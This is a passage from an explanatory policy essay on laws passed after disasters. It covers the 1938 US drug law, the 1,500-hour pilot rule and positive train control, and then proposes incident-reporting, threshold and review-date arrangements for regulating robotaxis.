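Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin studied this case in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). They describe a standard "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event causes a public outcry that forces politicians to regulate. The process was less spontaneous in Carpenter's later history of the FDA, which a former FDA employee summarises in Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*. In that account, the agency already wanted power over new drugs. The deaths got limited news coverage at first, and most victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. Public sympathy grew after an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl.

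An earlier poisoning shows how much this work mattered. In 1930 an adulterated ginger extract, which people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed thousands of Americans. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a victims' association claimed 30,000 members, but the law stayed the same. Neighbours and even some of the victims blamed the drinkers. The FDA lacked the power to demand safety tests in both 1930 and 1937, but this gap in the law led to reform only when the public considered the victims innocent.

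#### The law's later record

The new section proved useful in the early 1960s, when Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Under the old law, the company would not have needed her approval.

Congress then passed a second drug law in October 1962, after a Senate subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post* to revive a stalled bill. The law made companies prove that their drugs worked. This was a strange remedy for thalidomide, because the 1938 law had already kept it off the American market over doubts about its safety. Requiring proof of effectiveness had other merits, since it helped make controlled trials routine, but the near miss with thalidomide was not evidence for it.

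Both laws had drawbacks. Critics in the 1970s complained of a "drug lag", in which Europeans got new medicines before Americans did, and patients who die waiting for an effective drug rarely know that earlier approval might have saved them. Asterisk's reviewer argues that the lag has gone and that the FDA now reviews drugs faster than any other regulator. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress adopted animal testing "in haste" in 1938 and that drug developers have been stuck with it since, although animals predict human reactions poorly.

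A few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal. *Diethylene glycol* describes later deaths from the same chemical in other countries, including Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria in the 1990s. Those deaths are only weak evidence for the American law, because in many cases manufacturers used the chemical by mistake, and approving a recipe does not prevent that.

### The 1,500-hour rule for pilots

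On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. The plane had slowed too much on its approach. When a warning device shook the control column, the captain pulled back when he should have pushed forward, and the wings stalled.

Victims' families campaigned for stricter rules, as Pasciak describes on a Loyola University Chicago blog, and Congress responded with a law in 2010. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put the law into effect. A first officer, the second pilot on an airliner, now needs 1,500 hours of flying experience. The previous minimum was 250, according to AviationPros' *FAA Boosts Aviation Safety with New Pilot Qualification Standards* (2013). Pilots with military training or certain aviation degrees can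 start with fewer hours.

The 1,500-hour requirement would not have kept either Colgan pilot out of the cockpit, since the captain had about 3,400 hours and the first officer about 2,200. They mishandled a situation that a pilot can fly for thousands of hours without meeting, so total hours are a poor guide to how someone will handle it. California's 25,000-mile test for robotaxis on a new type of road has the same weakness.

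Other parts of the rule fit the crash better. First officers must qualify on the type of aircraft they fly. They must also complete a new training programme that covers stalls, according to AIN's *1,500-hour Pilot Rule Presents Challenges And Opportunities* (2013). A separate federal rule later in 2013 made airlines train pilots to recover from full stalls. But the hours requirement got most of the attention, probably because a number is easy to understand and check.

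The safety record since then looks excellent, but it can't show how much the extra 1,250 hours contributed, if anything. No American passenger airline had another crash with more than one death until January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, D.C. That run began four and a half years before the hours requirement took effect in August 2013, and airlines changed their training and rest rules during the same period.

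The drawbacks are easier to see. New pilots need more time and money before an airline can hire them, and regional airlines have blamed the rule for a shortage of crews. If an airline stops serving a small town, some of its passengers will drive instead, which is much more dangerous per mile.

### Automatic braking on the railways

On 12 September 2008, five months before the Colgan crash, a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people and injuring 102. The commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages. About five weeks later, a new law required railways to install positive train control on their main freight lines and on passenger routes.

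The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describes a computer on the train that continuously calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed and weight, the slope and the curves ahead. If the train is about to break a speed limit, pass a signal or enter a closed work zone, the computer warns the engineer. If the engineer doesn't respond in time, the computer applies the brakes, and the engineer can't override it until the train has stopped.

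The NTSB had wanted some form of train control since a 1969 collision in Darien, Connecticut. Over the next fifty years, it investigated 154 accidents that, by its count, train control could have prevented. About 300 people died in them, or about six a year.

#### What the regulator expected

In *Positive Train Control Systems*, a report for the Federal Railroad Administration, Roskind (2009) estimated costs and benefits over 20 years. He converted both into present values, which count a future dollar as worth less than a dollar today. The result depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a future dollar loses value each year.

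| Estimate over 20 years | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, low assumptions | $9.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Cost, expected | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Cost, high assumptions | $22.5 billion | $16.2 billion |
| Benefit from fewer accidents | $0.67 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Expected cost divided by benefit | 20 | 22 |

Even on the low assumptions, the cost was about 14 or 15 times the safety benefit. Roskind wrote that the costs "would far exceed the benefits", but Congress had left the agency no choice.

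Two things could have improved the balance of costs and benefits. First, train control might have saved fuel, improved timetables and moved freight from lorries to trains. Roskind estimated that such gains could close the gap within 20 to 25 years, but he warned that they depended on further investment and that cautious automatic braking might at first let fewer trains use a line. Second, train control might have prevented a disaster worse than any in the accident record, such as a collision that released poison gas in a city. The law covers lines that carry such gases, but the safety benefit would need to be about twenty times the estimate to match the cost.

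Congress could have considered all this before passing the 2008 law. At its request, the agency had delivered an economic analysis, *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004), four years before Chatsworth. Yet Jerry Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, found that the hearings and committee reports on the law contained no analysis of the problem's causes, alternative solutions, or costs and benefits.

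Such an analysis would have shown that most people who die in railway accidents are trespassers or motorists at level crossings, whom automatic braking does not protect. Rush and Moscoso (2026), in *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress*, report that better gates and barriers at crossings in North Carolina cut drivers' violations by up to 98%. Rush and Moscoso work for the railways' trade association, which has an interest in safety measures that governments help to pay for, but Congress had good reason to compare crossing improvements with automatic braking.

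#### What happened afterwards

Railways took 12 years and spent about $15 billion, as Carrier Management (2023) reported, and Congress extended the original 2015 deadline twice. Roskind expected equipment and development to cost $4.8 billion, excluding maintenance, at a 3% discount rate. Even after adjusting for inflation and discounting, the actual cost was more than double that estimate.

Accidents of this kind continued while the railways were installing the system. In May 2015, about seven months before the original deadline, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at about twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Train control would have slowed the train.

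Positive train control has covered 57,536 miles of route since 2020, and Canada's safety board calls it a significant advance. Rush and Moscoso credit it with reducing the most catastrophic accidents but give no count. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* reports that accidents involving human error fell by nearly 20% in a year. Installation had ended five years earlier, so train control can't explain much of that drop. The mandate has probably saved lives, but the same money could have saved many more elsewhere.

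### Do disasters make bad laws?

Many scholars distrust laws that follow a catastrophe. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes one prominent group that blames poor financial laws on crises, when angry voters push lawmakers to act in haste. Reason's *Fatal Amtrak Crash a Reminder of Congress' Misaligned Rail Safety Priorities* makes a similar criticism of train control, arguing that Congress tends to buy an expensive solution to the last accident in the news and ignore cheaper ways to prevent ordinary ones. The political scientist Moshe Maor calls this policy overreaction, meaning a policy that imposes costs without matching benefits.

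Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese add a point about hindsight. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* summarises it, critics and lawmakers usually blame regulation first after a national disaster. But some accidents will happen even under the best affordable rules. Suppose that good regulation limits a certain kind of disaster to one every 20 years on average. The chance of at least one in any given decade is still

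$$1 - e^{-10/20} \approx 0.39$$

Even a regulator who did everything right would face an angry hearing in about two decades out of five. A disaster alone therefore doesn't show that the rules were too weak, although an investigation may show that they were.

Officials who look only at past averages, by contrast, tend to underprepare for disasters that have not happened yet. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, notes that inquiries often find the earlier policy took too little account of extreme events. New Orleans's levees, for example, were built for "standard" hurricanes and failed in Hurricane Katrina.

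Defenders of these laws argue that disasters overcome resistance to reforms that were already justified. Cavers's account supports this argument. Safer medicines benefited everybody a little, while the drug makers, apple growers and newspapers who opposed parts of the bill each had a lot at stake. Without the deaths, drug makers might have kept the right to sell untested drugs for years. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a similar deadlock over oil pollution.

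A long campaign for a reform doesn't prove that the reform was justified. The NTSB had asked for train control for nearly four decades before the Chatsworth crash, yet the estimated benefits were far below the cost. The NTSB's job is to find what would have prevented an accident, and it doesn't have to consider whether the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere.

Governments can respond to the same disaster in different ways. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, eds., 2017) compares how governments changed their rules after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France and the United States kept theirs running and revised their safety requirements. It is hard to explain both responses if all such laws are overreactions.

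The three American laws suggest that a more useful test is whether the event revealed something new and whether the rule dealt with it. The elixir revealed that any company could sell an untested poison, and the new-drug section closed that gap. The Colgan crash revealed a weakness in how pilots handled a stall, but the hours requirement mostly addressed something else. Investigators had documented accidents like Chatsworth since 1969, so the crash gave Congress almost no new reason to think that train control was worth its price.

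The amount of discretion Congress left to the regulator also mattered. The 1938 law let the FDA judge each drug and change its tests as science improved. The later laws fixed a number of hours and a type of equipment, and the agencies had to impose them whatever their own analysis found. In *Regulation, Logic, and Ideology*, Mashaw asked how legislatures can act quickly without making large errors through "hasty generalization". One solution is to give an agency flexible power, though this depends on the agency having good information.

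### Connecting incidents to statistics

Several existing arrangements help regulators learn from one accident without committing to a permanent and expensive remedy. By late 2026, some of them applied to driverless cars.

| Arrangement | Federal government | California |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | NTSB, in cases it selects | No equivalent body; the DMV can demand video and data |
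| Reporting duties | Crashes, without mileage | Also stalls, system failures, hard braking and mileage |
| Thresholds set in advance | No standard for how well the software drives | "Unreasonable risk" and "imminent hazard", with no numbers |
| Temporary restrictions | Mainly recalls, which repair a defect | Limits on place, speed, weather or fleet size |
| Review dates | Zoox's exemption expires after two years | None for the freeway ban |

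#### Independent investigation

An investigator who neither makes the rules nor sells the cars has less reason to defend them. The NTSB plays that role for trains and planes, and it has investigated driverless cars in Tempe, Santa Monica and Austin. After the 2023 Cruise crash, the company's own lawyers examined what its staff had told officials but not whether the cars were safe. An independent team with the complete video could have answered both questions.

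An investigation would not have replaced the DMV's suspension. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe death, and a regulator can't leave a dangerous car on the road that long. Investigations are better suited to working out what should happen after an emergency restriction, including whether other companies' cars have the same fault.

#### Reports that count successes

Train control has a reporting rule that would suit robotaxis. Railways must report how often the system fails to start, cuts out or malfunctions. They must also report how often it stopped a train and could reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024). The agency's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) explains that it dropped a duplicate twice-yearly report in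 2025 but kept the quarterly ones. Railway workers can also report close calls in confidence, and NASA's *Positive Train Control Study* (2021) analysed their reports about the system.

The federal reporting order for driverless cars covers crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that enters a closed lane and leaves without crashing. California's rules come closer to covering such incidents, but they don't require companies to count the situations their cars handled safely. If companies had been routinely required to report how many closures their cars passed correctly, the DMV could have compared Waymo's software before and after the 2026 recall. Robotaxis have no crew to report close calls, but remote staff and road workers see many of them.

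#### Thresholds set before the incident

With a threshold, a regulator commits to act when a failure rate passes a set level. Officials can choose that level calmly, before there is a victim or a video of an incident, and the company knows what to expect. California has no such threshold, and a badly chosen one could do harm.

Suppose that officials tolerate one wrongful entry for every 1,000 closed lanes that a fleet meets, and that the fleet meets 2,000 in four weeks. They would expect two entries, but chance alone will sometimes produce more. The Poisson distribution, which also describes rare crashes, gives the probability that a trigger goes off:

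| Trigger in four weeks | Fleet at the tolerated rate | Fleet five times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more entries | 32% | 99.7% |
| 6 or more entries | 1.7% | 93% |

The lower trigger would restrict an acceptable fleet about a third of the time. The higher one rarely would, and it would still catch most bad fleets. California's SB 1246, the bill on stalled robotaxis, would allow the state to suspend a permit after three violations, regardless of fleet size. Under a fixed count, a company that grew tenfold without getting any worse would reach the limit about ten times as fast, while a small company with poor software might never reach it.

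Regulators would also have to count events rather than vehicles, so the three Waymos that entered one closure near Burlingame would count as a single failure. No list of thresholds would have included a car that kept driving with a person underneath it. Regulators need discretion to act after the first failure that severe.

A threshold gives a company a reason to report fewer incidents. Massengill first sent telegrams asking for its elixir back without saying that it was deadly. So officials need another source, such as highway patrol records or workers' cameras, to check the count.

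#### Restrictions that can end

The harm a mistaken rule does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Railways can't recover the $15 billion they spent on train control. If the DMV was too cautious about Waymo on freeways, it can let the cars back on, and the harm will be some months of longer trips. Regulators can therefore justify a reversible restriction on weaker evidence than a permanent rule would need.

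A temporary rule can last for years, as Atlanta's scooter curfew did. The DMV has no deadline for deciding on its freeway ban, and a company facing an open-ended restriction can't tell whether more testing would help.

#### Review dates

The federal government has set one useful end date. Its exemption for Zoox's vehicles without steering wheels lasts two years, so NHTSA will have to decide again with data from as many as 2,500 cars. Congress set no end date for the pilot-hours or train-control laws.

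Congress could have learned a great deal about pilots from a scheduled review. Airlines already employ some pilots who started with fewer than 1,500 hours, and regulators could compare them with the rest, both in training and on the job. The two groups differ in education as well as experience, so the comparison would need care, but it would be better evidence than the absence of crashes.

Critics of hasty financial laws have proposed that such laws expire unless Congress renews them. Expiry is risky for rules meant to prevent rare disasters. If the new-drug section had needed renewal in the 1950s, drug companies could have fought it when few voters remembered the elixir, a few years before thalidomide. A compulsory public review would make officials examine the rule while it stayed in force.

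Short deadlines suit restrictions on driverless cars better, because evidence builds up quickly. The DMV could review the freeway ban every 90 days, publish how many closures the test cars had handled and how many they had entered, and explain why it was keeping or lifting the ban.
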